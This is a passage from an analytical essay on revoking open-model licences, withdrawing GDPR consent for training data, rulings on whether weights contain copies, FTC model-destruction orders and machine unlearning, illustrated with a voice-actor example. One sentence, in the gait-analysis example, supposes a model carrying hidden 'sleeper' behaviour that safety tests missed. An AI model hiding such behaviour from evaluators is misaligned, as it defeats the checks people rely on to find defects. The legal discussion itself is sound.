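The developer's right over the weights is less certain than the wording of the licences suggests. Developers generally rely on copyright, and American copyright law requires a human author. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights probably have no human author. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register images made only by typing a prompt,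 because it thinks the prompt resembles instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the same comparison fits training at least as well. They add that copyright does not protect procedures or methods of operation, and that weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads weights copies them exactly, much as someone who pirates a program does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, because gathering everything available on the internet involves too little creative choice. That objection is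 weaker for a small, carefully chosen dataset, such as one narrator's recordings, but the developer would still have to show that the trained model counts as a derivative of the collection.

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether people who train a model become its authors by choosing the data, algorithms and parameters. It also explores the idea that weights are a compressed version of the training set. If they are, copyright in the training material would extend to the weights, but much of that copyright belongs to writers, artists and photographers. A developer would be unwise to rely on this argument, because copyright owners use it against AI companies in court.

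Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent on whether model weights are protected by copyright. GitHub acted on Meta's copyright complaint about LLaMA without any court deciding whether Meta had a copyright in the weights. The software that runs a model is more likely to be protected, but this gives the developer little control, since other programs can usually load the same weights.

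If weights turn out to have no copyright, the developer can still rely on contract law. Someone who clicked "I Accept" before downloading Llama made a promise to Meta and can be sued for breaking it. But courts in some parts of the United States will not enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright law allows people to copy. A contract also binds only the people who made it.

The limits of contract matter most for people who never accepted the licence. Henderson and Lemley report that users regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. Suppose a student gets Llama 4 from one of these copies and never sees Meta's terms. Meta's licence treats using the model as agreement to the terms, but most American courts would ask whether he had reasonable notice of them. He had none, so Meta probably has no contract with him. Revoking the licence wouldn't change his position,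 whether or not copyright protects the weights. If it does, he never had a licence and has been infringing since he downloaded them, so Meta can sue him without revoking anything. If it doesn't, he never needed a licence, so revoking one takes nothing from him.

The second requirement, a term allowing the developer to end the permission, has to be in the licence from the start. Some developers try to control use through a separate policy instead. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined. But it released those models under permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0, and neither the licences nor the model cards (the descriptions on the download pages) mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the Apache licence leaves no room for such restrictions because it grants such broad rights and lists all the conditions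 for redistributing the work.

Developers may find it difficult to tell users that their licence has ended. Programmers share code and models through Git, the version-tracking system that underlies both GitHub and Hugging Face, and a copied project has no live connection through which the developer could send a change of licence. The user may also have got the model from an intermediate project that nobody maintains any more. Stability requires commercial users to register, which should give it a way to contact them, but it has no such list of the hobbyists who run its models at home.

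Finally, the developer has to be willing to sue. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use, although violations were common. The licences for Stable Diffusion prohibited harassment, yet people regularly modified the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models in this way, but the models' developers did not.

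It may not even be clear who can sue. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, imagines that one organisation releases a model, a second company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him. Mitchell, a lawyer, could not tell from the licence whether the original developer, the second company or he himself could sue the harasser. Nor could he tell whether the second company had to enforce the restrictions or merely make them enforceable. Even a successful lawsuit may produce only a promise to stop.

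Mitchell does think that a credible legal threat deters some people, mainly those who read licences, can be identified and have something to lose. A speech company with customers might stop using a model after one legal letter, even if the developer's claim would have failed in court. An anonymous person with a copy of the same model has much less reason to stop.

A statute could require a licensee to stop using a model even if copyright does not protect the weights. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires certain AI systems to embed hidden marks in their output that identify it as AI-generated. The provision that Henderson and Lemley quote requires a company to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled the marks, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This rule is hard to reconcile with an irrevocable licence, though, and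 the company can act only against a licensee it knows about. Henderson and Lemley would rather have statutes that prohibit harmful uses directly than depend on private licences.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and the new use policy

A licence can limit where a model is shared even without a lawsuit. In June 2024, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a licence that also covered derived versions. Because of that, Civitai, a website where people share image models and generate pictures with them, suspended the model and its fine-tunes. Stability had not revoked anything, but Civitai did not want to accumulate fine-tunes that another company might have a say over.

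In July, Stability conceded that the licence had caused "confusion and concern in the community", as Digital Trends reported. It replaced the licence with the more generous Community License, which allows free commercial use by people and organisations with annual revenue below $1 million. Civitai then lifted its ban. The new licence still covers fine-tunes, adapters and models derived from the original model's output, and requires users to delete them on termination.

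A year later Stability used another part of the Community License, a clause requiring users to follow the company's acceptable use policy "as may be updated from time to time". From 31 July 2025, Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibited sexually explicit content, even for people who run the weights on their own machines. Someone who had downloaded Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024 to make legal erotic art was now in breach if he continued. The change partly revoked his licence, although he had done nothing wrong and had agreed to the new terms only through the original clause about updates.

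Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) describes how the site complied. It stopped offering the affected Stability models in its own image generator, along with 563 adapters, merges and other derived versions. It also removed fewer than 6,000 explicit images made with these models and gave their uploaders seven days to download them. But it left the derived versions available for download, so people could still run them on their own machines.

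The new policy did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5 or the later, larger SDXL because of their licences. Civitai's list of affected models did include SDXL Turbo, a close relative of SDXL with a different licence. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the OpenRAIL licence from 2022, and SDXL had its successor, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022). The earlier licence has a fixed list of prohibited uses, which doesn't include sexually explicit content as such, and no clause that allows the licensor to extend it. Stability addressed its new policy to anyone who uses its technology, but for self-hosted weights it named only its own research, community and enterprise licences. Users of the older models could carry on as before, and Civitai continued to host explicit images made with them.

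### The proposal for modifiable licences

Stability could change its rules almost at will, while developers who use Apache 2.0 can't change them at all. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a middle option, which would add a "modifiable" version of each common open-source licence, labelled with an M, as in M-Apache or M-MIT. The developer could then require users to switch to a newer version of a model, accept new restrictions on its use, or stop using it entirely.

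Several safeguards would limit these powers. The developer would have to treat users in a similar position alike, so it could not single out a competitor or someone suing it. It would have to act in good faith to prevent harm or legal liability, and could not revoke a free licence simply to start charging for the model. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on the notice. Users would get time to comply, with more time for harder changes.

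New restrictions would also have to be clear enough for users to follow. Gagnon and colleagues would reject a ban on "evil purposes" as too subjective, and they would not allow a rule that dictates the technical environment in which people run the model. But a developer could require users to assess a system's likely effects before they deploy it.

The proposal's example is a model that analyses body movement, including gait (the way people walk), to help prevent accidents at work. The developer releases it under a modifiable licence with no restrictions on use, then discovers that people are using the gait analysis for mass surveillance. It bans all users from using the model for surveillance, including those it has no reason to suspect. The developer could also learn that employers are using gait analysis to decide which workers need a break, and that the model puts women at a significant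 disadvantage. It could then ban that use and offer additional software to deal with the bias. If there are too many possible abuses, or the model turns out to contain hidden "sleeper" behaviour that safety tests missed, the developer could consider revoking the licence completely. Users would have thirty days to comply with each change.

The example works well for an employer who reads the notices. Suppose a warehouse uses the model only to detect unsafe lifting. The first two bans don't affect it, but a full revocation takes away a tool that was helping to prevent injuries. The developer has to revoke the licence for everybody, so it can't exempt the warehouse. A surveillance company that ignores the notice still has a working model. Full revocation could therefore leave the model only with its less careful users.

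A modifiable licence provides the missing term, but it doesn't create a copyright in the weights or help the developer find users. Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge that Git has no effective "kill switch". They suggest an opt-in newsletter about licence changes, though they recognise that some people would see this as gatekeeping and that the developer would have to maintain a list of email addresses. Platforms such as Hugging Face could notify users automatically, and companies could check for changes with the software they already use to monitor open-source licences. These measures would mainly help people who are willing to comply but haven't heard about the change.

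The draft clauses also protect users less than the proposal does. Gagnon and colleagues say that users should have time to comply, but their clauses for M-Apache and M-MIT don't include such a period. The M-Apache draft adds two sections but includes no instruction to remove the word "irrevocable" from the existing copyright grant. The new sections may still take effect, because Apache makes the grant subject to the licence's other terms. But a company that had invested heavily in a model would have an obvious argument against the revocation of its licence.

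### The case for a permanent licence

An irrevocable licence protects people who build on a model if its developer later wants to withdraw permission. In the audiobook example, the speech company made the actor's voice by fine-tuning another firm's speech model. If that firm could revoke its licence, the company might have to stop selling the voice even though the actor and the publisher both wanted to continue. The company would lose what it had spent on recording, training and testing, and the actor might lose future fees. Neither she nor the publisher would have a contract with the firm that caused the loss.

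The Free Software Foundation, which has campaigned for users' freedom to run and change software, says in a passage that Gagnon and colleagues quote that users' freedoms must be "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong". Under this standard, a developer can act against someone who violates the licence, but cannot withdraw permission from everyone because a few people misused the model or because the developer has become more cautious.

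Developers sometimes change their minds. Stability AI told the US Congress in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* that open releases let developers "freely use, integrate, or adapt" a model. It later prohibited people from using some of its models to make a whole category of images. A developer can also be sold to a buyer with different interests. The good-faith requirement would probably bind the new owner too, but Gagnon and colleagues allow revocation to "prevent liability to the licensor", and a buyer worried about liability could honestly give that reason for withdrawing almost any model. A small business that disagreed would have to challenge the decision in court, which might cost more than replacing the model.

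Gagnon and colleagues accept that some users would avoid modifiable licences because of this uncertainty. They reply that companies increasingly design their products to work with several language models, so that they can adopt better ones or avoid relying on a single supplier. Such a company could replace a revoked model. This is a good answer for a business that sends ordinary prompts to a general model, but a much weaker one for the speech company, whose product consists of changes to one set of weights. Gagnon and colleagues also warn that replacing a model can require substantial testing and fine-tuning.

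They also reply that a right to withdraw might lead to more releases. Developers can't always protect themselves from lawsuits by disclaiming responsibility. Quebec law does not allow people to waive liability for bodily harm, and many common-law jurisdictions won't enforce a disclaimer that covers gross negligence. A developer that could end the licence after finding a serious defect might be more willing to publish the model, and a court might take the withdrawal into account when it calculates damages. If the developer would otherwise have published nothing, users would get a revocable licence instead of none. But a developer that would have chosen Apache 2.0 anyway might switch to M-Apache, which would leave users worse off. Gagnon and colleagues offer no evidence about which effect would be larger.

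Both sides might accept a time limit on revocation. If the developer's power to revoke expired after a year, it would cover a mistake like WizardLM 2, which Microsoft regretted within hours, and long-term users would have some security after that. The developer could not revoke the licence over a defect discovered later, however. The draft clauses contain no such limit.

Developers show little sign of wanting modifiable licences. Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 425 of their 500 models. None of the licences they name is an M-licence, though they don't name every one. Permissive open-source licences accounted for 61.4% of the models, and custom licences that include a use policy, such as Meta's, for another 17.8%. Their survey does not cover models released later in 2026. Chae and colleagues propose their own revision of Apache 2.0 for AI models, with a built-in use policy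 and a section on data, but the changes they describe do not include a power to revoke.

Stability's Community License comes closest to a modifiable licence on a widely known model. The company calls the permission it grants revocable and can add restrictions by updating its policy. But it did not promise in the licence to treat users alike, to make changes only to prevent harm or liability, or to give users time to comply.

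## Withdrawing consent to data that a model was trained on

Unlike a developer that revokes a licence, a person whose data was used to train a model does not have to show that she has rights over the weights. The GDPR gives her rights over information about herself, even if somebody else owns the recordings and she has no contract with the company using them. She can exercise those rights against any "controller", a person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the audiobook example, the speech company is a controller, and a business that downloads the weights and puts the voice in its own product becomes one too.

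### Withdrawal, erasure and notice

Article 7(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to withdraw consent and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal applies only to later use of the data. If the actor validly agreed to the training in 2024 and withdraws her consent in 2026, the company did nothing unlawful by training on her recordings before then. After she withdraws, it needs another legal ground for anything it does with the recordings, including storing them.

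Article 17 lets the actor have her data erased if she has withdrawn consent and the company has no other ground for keeping it. It also covers data that the company used unlawfully or no longer needs. The company can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data to defend a legal claim. Article 19 requires the company to tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the actor asks who the recipients are, the company must tell her.

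These articles let her make the company stop using the recordings and delete them, but none of the articles mentions what a model has already learned.

Consent is also only one of several legal grounds. The speech company might say that it needed the recordings to perform its contract with the actor, in which case she never gave consent in the GDPR's sense and has none to withdraw. Developers of large language models, who train on text by millions of people they have never dealt with, often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those people's. A person can then object under Article 21, but this right is weaker than the right to withdraw consent. She has to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the company can carry on if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings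 together Europe's national regulators, explains this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

The EDPB suggests that developers could offer more than the law requires, such as an unconditional opt-out or a delay between collecting data and training on it. Either would let people act before the model is trained. After training, their rights extend to the model only if it contains personal data.

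### When weights contain personal data

Ireland's regulator put that question to the EDPB in September 2024, and the EDPB answered in December that it depends on the model. Weights hold no records that anyone could look up, but they may still have absorbed information about people in a form that somebody can get out again. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could:

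- extract personal data about that person directly from the model;
- obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

When judging whether a model is anonymous, regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. These depend on factors such as the cost, the time needed, the available technology and how unusual a person's data are. Regulators can also examine how well the model resisted known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. A developer can't simply assert that its model is anonymous. If its documents don't support the claim, a regulator may find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

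The actor can skip most of this test. The EDPB gives a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice as an example of a model that cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to produce information about that person. She would need the full test only if the company also trained its next general speech model on her recordings.

The EDPB says that regulators may reach different conclusions about the anonymity of a model that only employees can use and one that is open to an unknown number of people with unknown methods of attack. A developer that publishes its model's weights will therefore find it harder to argue that they are anonymous. Publication may give the people in the training data a legal claim over the model while leaving the developer unable to satisfy it in full.

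### Using a model that somebody trained unlawfully

The EDPB was also asked what happens later if a developer had no legal ground for the training. It considered three scenarios.

In the simplest scenario, the developer goes on to use a model that still contains the personal data. Regulators have to decide, case by case, how far the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. They can fine the developer or restrict what it does with the data. They can also order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. Any such order must be proportionate, so a regulator may consider whether retraining would be enough, what risks the model poses to people, and what a remedy would cost.

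In another scenario, a second company deploys the model. The EDPB expects that company to have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found a breach, with a more thorough check where the risks are greater. This could affect copies made before a ruling. Suppose a French regulator rules that the speech company had no right to train on the actor's recordings. An audiobook retailer that downloaded the weights the year before would still have them, but it could no longer justify using them by saying it had no reason to doubt that they were trained lawfully.

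The remaining scenario, in which the developer anonymises the model before anyone deploys it, is less helpful to people who want to withdraw. The GDPR doesn't apply to running the anonymised model, and the unlawful training doesn't affect its later use, though regulators can still act against the developer over the training. Data protection law covers information about a person, and a model can benefit from her data without retaining such information, so the law offers little to someone who objects to a model having learned from her at all, rather than to what it may reveal about her.

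All three scenarios concern training that was unlawful from the start. They fit Gayanne Potter, who argues that she never consented to an AI voice, better than an actor who agreed and later changed her mind. That actor would have to argue that the voice model contains her personal data and that the company no longer has a legal ground for storing or running it. For a voice clone, this argument could well lead to the same result.

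### Getty and GEMA

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used to train it, a related question in copyright law. Their answers seem at first to be opposite.

The London case was between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette, it had no evidence that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK. It still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the weights for download. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, so the weights did not have to be a physical object to qualify. But she held that a thing can't be an infringing copy unless it has contained a copy at some point. A memory chip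 in an earlier case had counted as an infringing copy during the fraction of a second in which it held part of a copied game, but the weights of Stable Diffusion had never held any of Getty's pictures.

This ruling is narrower than it sounds. Getty argued that Stability had used copies to make the weights, and that this was enough to support its claim. It did not argue that the weights contained its pictures, so the court heard no evidence that the model had memorised a particular photograph.

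Smith also made findings in case a higher court disagreed with her. People in the UK had downloaded versions of Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and each download would count as an import. People who used Stability's hosted service imported nothing, because the model stayed on servers abroad. If Getty won on this point, the law would apply to the downloaded copies, which Stability can't retrieve, but not to the hosted model, which it can switch off.

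Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* notes.

GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics and won. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court treated both the lyrics memorised in a model and the lyrics it produced in reply to prompts as reproductions. An exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to prepare the training data, but not the training itself. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure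 in Germany, and lists an appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The court recognised that OpenAI would find it hard to remove lyrics from a trained model, but still held it responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI might comply by filtering and limiting output, and by licensing the lyrics or retraining future versions. But if weights that contain the lyrics are themselves a copy, it's hard to see how filtering the output would comply with an order not to store the lyrics.

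The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticises the court for relying on short fragments, such as a 25-word chorus, to conclude that a model is a copy. It argues that memorised text comes from many parts of the model interacting and has no single location. This is a good reason not to think the weights contain a separate file of lyrics, but a less persuasive reason to say the lyrics aren't there. A compressed file doesn't contain readable text either, and people can still get the text out.

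The evidence explains much of the difference between the two rulings. GEMA could show that the models produced its lyrics, whereas Getty had no memorised pictures to point to. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) draws a comparison with an American case that authors brought against Meta. An expert in that case could not get Llama to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the authors' books, and the judge never considered whether the weights were copies. On this approach, copyright owners may have to prove what a model contains one work at a time.

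A higher court could change either result, but neither appeal will decide what the voice actor can demand, because data protection law has a different test. The model that clones her voice may be unable to reproduce any sentence she recorded. If so, its weights arguably contain no copy of the recordings, but they would still contain personal data because the model imitates her. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion also concerns output, which a provider can filter while it hosts the model.

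### The French regulator's guidance

The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, gives the most practical account of a developer's obligations in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (5 January 2026). The page covers requests about models that are not anonymous, which the CNIL says generally include large language models.

The developer first has to find the person's data in the model. This is easy with a voice clone, but with a language model it may be impossible without her help. The developer may ask her for prompts that seem to bring out her data. She could, for example, try to get the model to complete a passage from an article about her. If she succeeds, the model may have memorised the article, or it may have predicted the words without having memorised them. The data may also have come from a web search attached to the model, in which case she would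 have to complain about the search instead.

The CNIL then describes two main remedies, retraining the model and filtering its output. Retraining without her data is better because it removes the data from the weights. The developer can collect requests and deal with them in one retraining. It normally has a month to answer a request and can extend this by two months if the work is complex. If it can't retrain in that time, it can filter the model's output until the next version is ready, or indefinitely if retraining would be disproportionate.

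Filters have to be hard to circumvent. The CNIL prefers a general rule against producing personal data over a blacklist of people who have objected, because an attacker could use the blacklist's effects on the output to work out who is on it. It also notes that the most robust filters are part of the system around the model, not the model itself. This makes little difference on a hosted service, but if the weights are public, anyone can run them without the filter, and the person's data are still in the model. Filters are also no use for a voice clone, since everything it produces is in the person's voice.

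How much a developer must do depends on what is at stake for the person and what the remedy would cost. The CNIL gives two examples:

- A public figure asks a developer to erase him from a large language model that accurately describes the functions of certain public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
- A model for insurance companies has learned from real claims, and a man discovers that it reveals the financial settlement of his own. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

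The examples are sensible, but many cases fall between them. For instance, a private person might find that a very large model can output something embarrassing about them. They would have the same grievance as the insured man but face the same obstacle as the public figure. The CNIL warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse, if techniques for unlearning and for identifying people in models improve.

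The voice actor has a strong case under these criteria as long as her voice is in a separate adapter, because the company can delete the adapter at little expense. If the company has used her recordings to train a general model, it can argue that retraining the model would cost too much to do for one person.

A company doesn't have to keep details that identify people in a dataset just so that they can withdraw later, if it told them so and they agreed on that basis. The CNIL gives the example of telling people when their data can't be erased from the model. This is reasonable because keeping names attached to recordings creates its own privacy risk. But someone who agrees on those terms may have no way to use her right to withdraw.

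### Older versions and anonymous downloaders

After the developer retrains a model without the withdrawn data, other people still have copies of the old one. The CNIL says that the developer must give its users the new version, if necessary through a contract that allows them to use only a regularly updated version. It also recommends encouraging people who received earlier versions to delete or replace them. To help with notices under Article 19, developers could distribute data through an interface that they control, or at least keep a log of downloads.

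A business customer will probably comply, because it has signed the contract, the developer knows its address, and it has to justify any continued use of the old version to a regulator as a controller in its own right. This is better than relying on a licence alone, because the business has duties under the GDPR even if nobody owns the weights, and even if it got them from someone who had removed the licence.

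The company can't notify the stranger with the quantised voice on his laptop, because he downloaded the file without giving his name, and Article 19 doesn't require notification where it is impossible. If he got the file from a re-upload, he has probably never agreed to use only the latest version. Even if he sees a message encouraging him to delete the file, that doesn't oblige him to do so. And if he only uses the voice to listen to novels at home, the GDPR may not apply to him, because it exempts purely personal or household activities.

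He would lose that exemption if he sold recordings in the actor's voice or made them public. She would then have rights against him, but she would have to find him first, and he might live outside Europe. Even a well-known foreign company can spend years disputing a regulator's jurisdiction, and few regulators would put that much effort into pursuing one hobbyist. For example, the Court of Appeal in London was due to hear a case in October 2026 between the UK regulator and Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search service from photographs on the internet, about the territorial scope of the GDPR (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*).

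In practice, the GDPR gives the actor a good claim against the speech company, a reasonable claim against businesses that use its model, and almost no claim against an anonymous private user. A withdrawal under a licence often fails to provide a claim against those businesses.

### Orders to destroy a model

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to destroy models as well as data. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces the practice to 2019. These are four of the main cases:

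| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users to collect their data, then using the data to target advertising | The data, and any algorithms or equations that originated even partly from them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition, and keeping photos after they deactivated their accounts | The photos it should have deleted, and models developed even partly with the data at issue |
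| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Unlawfully collecting children's data through a weight-loss app | Models and algorithms developed even partly with those data |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals | Customers' photos and videos from the programme, and all data, models and algorithms derived from them |

The FTC continued to use similar wording, including in its January 2025 orders against the location data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. It sometimes asked for less, as when it required the doorbell maker Ring to destroy models built from customers' videos unless this was technically infeasible.

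Everalbum comes closest to a case of withdrawn consent, because its users had closed their accounts and thought their photos were gone. Amazon's partly similar case in 2023 ended differently. The FTC accused the company of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, training on them, and deceiving parents about deletion. The parents got the recordings deleted, but, as Wilf-Townsend points out, the order let Amazon keep the models it had already built. It only barred the company from using recordings to create or improve models after the date on which it should have deleted them.

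It's hard to tell whether anybody checked that the models were gone, because published accounts of these cases concentrate on what the companies had to destroy. FTC orders commonly require a company to report in writing on how it has complied. Such a report is useful because lying in it is risky, but it can't prove that no copy remains on a forgotten backup. Verifying deletion is an unsolved problem even for a model that has never left its developer's servers.

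An order also applies only to the company that receives it. Everalbum had developed face recognition for business customers as well as for its own app. If a customer had a copy of the model on its own machines, an order telling Everalbum to destroy its models would not by itself have required the customer to delete that copy. For an open-weight model, the regulator would need a separate order for every holder it could find.

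When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on whether model destruction is a proper remedy, because the FTC settles nearly all its privacy cases. That may change, because private parties have started to ask for this remedy. *The New York Times*, for instance, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and has asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles.

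### Is destroying a model too harsh?

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must delete the whole model if any part of the training data was unlawful, however little that part contributed. The rule was not obviously unjust to Cambridge Analytica, whose models seem to have owed most of their value to the Facebook data. But it would be absurd for GPT-4 if the only unlawful item in its training data were John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules*. Nobody can say exactly how much the novel added to the model's value, but it was obviously very little.

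The threat of destruction could also distort lawsuits. A person with a small claim could put a company's most valuable asset at risk and demand a large payment for not enforcing the order. Wilf-Townsend does not object to such a bargain if most of the model's value comes from that person's data, but if almost none of it does, she would be collecting money for other people's contributions.

Defenders of the remedy reply that anything milder lets companies profit from breaking the law. Companies usually want data to train something, so they may be willing to delete it once they have. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that the fine did not take away the value that Google's algorithm had gained from training on the data. A large enough fine could deter companies just as well, but it would not protect people whose private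 information the model can reveal, because the model would still be running.

Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this and proposes that, before ordering destruction, courts estimate how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data, ask whether the company knew what it was doing, compare the harm on each side, and look for a milder remedy. This is close to what the EDPB already tells European regulators to do, and it seems right for large models. It also makes the case of a voice in an adapter easy, since a court can order the company to destroy the adapter but not the general speech model.

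People who acquired a model in good faith are a harder case because they often can't trace its training data. One organisation may have collected the data, another trained the model and a third adapted it. Wilf-Townsend compares these people to a landowner who mistakenly builds slightly over the boundary. If removing the building would be very expensive, courts have usually let it stand and made the builder pay. He would treat a model similarly if its user had no reason to suspect the data, the unlawful part was small, retraining would cost a great deal and the model did the victim little continuing harm. The user's innocence counts for less if the model goes on exposing somebody's private information and nobody can prevent it.

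The comparison works well for a victim who mainly wants money, such as an actor who feels underpaid and might be content to let an innocent audiobook retailer keep her voice for a fee. It works badly for an actor who wants her voice to no longer be used, because she didn't ask for money. The retailer could also pass its weights on to others, while a building stays where it is, so a court that lets the retailer keep them may be allowing more than one intrusion.

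Existing copies also make it harder to judge whether a remedy is proportionate. If thousands of people have already downloaded the voice, destroying the retailer's copy may ruin its product without making the voice any harder to find. The retailer could reasonably complain that it bears the whole burden of the withdrawal because it is the only holder the court can locate. The actor could reply that thousands of customers hear the retailer's copy, and that a copy on a stranger's laptop does her much less harm.

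## What machine unlearning can and cannot remove

If removing the actor's recordings from a general model requires retraining it, the speech company may be able to refuse because of the cost. Machine unlearning aims to remove data at a much lower cost. It works for small models whose developers planned for withdrawals. In large language models, most methods have left the material in the weights and only made it harder to extract, although several methods from 2026 have done much better in tests.

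### What counts as success

The usual definition of unlearning compares the edited model with one that never had the data. Suppose the company trained its general model on a dataset D, which includes the actor's recordings, S. It could discard that model and train a new one on D∖S, the dataset without the recordings. Unlearning is a shortcut in which the company edits the old model instead. It succeeds if the edited model could just as well have come from the retraining.

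This has to be a claim about probabilities, because training involves chance. The weights start from random values and the model sees the data in a random order, so two runs on the same recordings produce different weights. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard definition, which dates from 2021. It requires two inequalities:

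Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

- A is the training method, so A(D) is the original model's weights and A(D∖S) is what retraining would produce.
- S is the "forget set", the data that someone has withdrawn.
- U is the unlearning method. It takes the original weights, the forget set and the full dataset, and returns new weights.
- R is any set of possible weights. The inequalities must hold for every such set, so that no feature of the weights gives the edit away.
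- ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. When ε is 0, e^ε is 1 and the ratio allows no difference.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of the ratio.

If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and retraining would produce weights in some set R 20% of the time, the unlearning method must produce weights in R between about 17% and 23% of the time. If ε and δ are both 0, the two probabilities must be equal for every R. This is exact unlearning, the standard that Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues set for their own method in *Machine Unlearning* (2019).

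A model can meet this definition and still do well on the withdrawn data. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that tells cats from dogs. After forgetting a photo of one dog, it should still recognise that dog, because a model trained without the photo would have recognised it too. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a language model trained on a set of BBC news articles scored 63.9 out of 100 on questions about them. A model trained without those articles scored 33.1, so an unlearned model should score about 33, and a score of zero would mean that something had gone wrong. Achille and colleagues warn that forcing a model to do badly on particular data can make those data more conspicuous.

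No one can confirm exact unlearning just by inspecting the weights, because training twice on the same data can give different weights and training on different data can give the same ones, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out. The evidence has to come from how the company produced the new model, so the actor would have to rely on the company's records. Bourtoule and colleagues' definition also assumes that the company is honest.

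The size of ε matters a good deal for someone who contributed many recordings. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Bourtoule and colleagues reject it as a substitute for unlearning because the limit is never zero. Under the approximate definition, though, a model trained this way already satisfies a request to remove one record, so the company need not do anything. For *k* records, the standard guarantee weakens from ε to *k*ε. With ε = 0.01 and a thousand recordings, *k*ε is 10, so the guarantee allows two probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, which gives the actor little protection.

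### Exact unlearning by training in pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting each record's effect to part of the model. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a small model on each in isolation. The system then combines the small models' answers, for instance by majority vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice. To remove a record, the developer goes back to the weights saved just before that record's slice and repeats the training from there without it.

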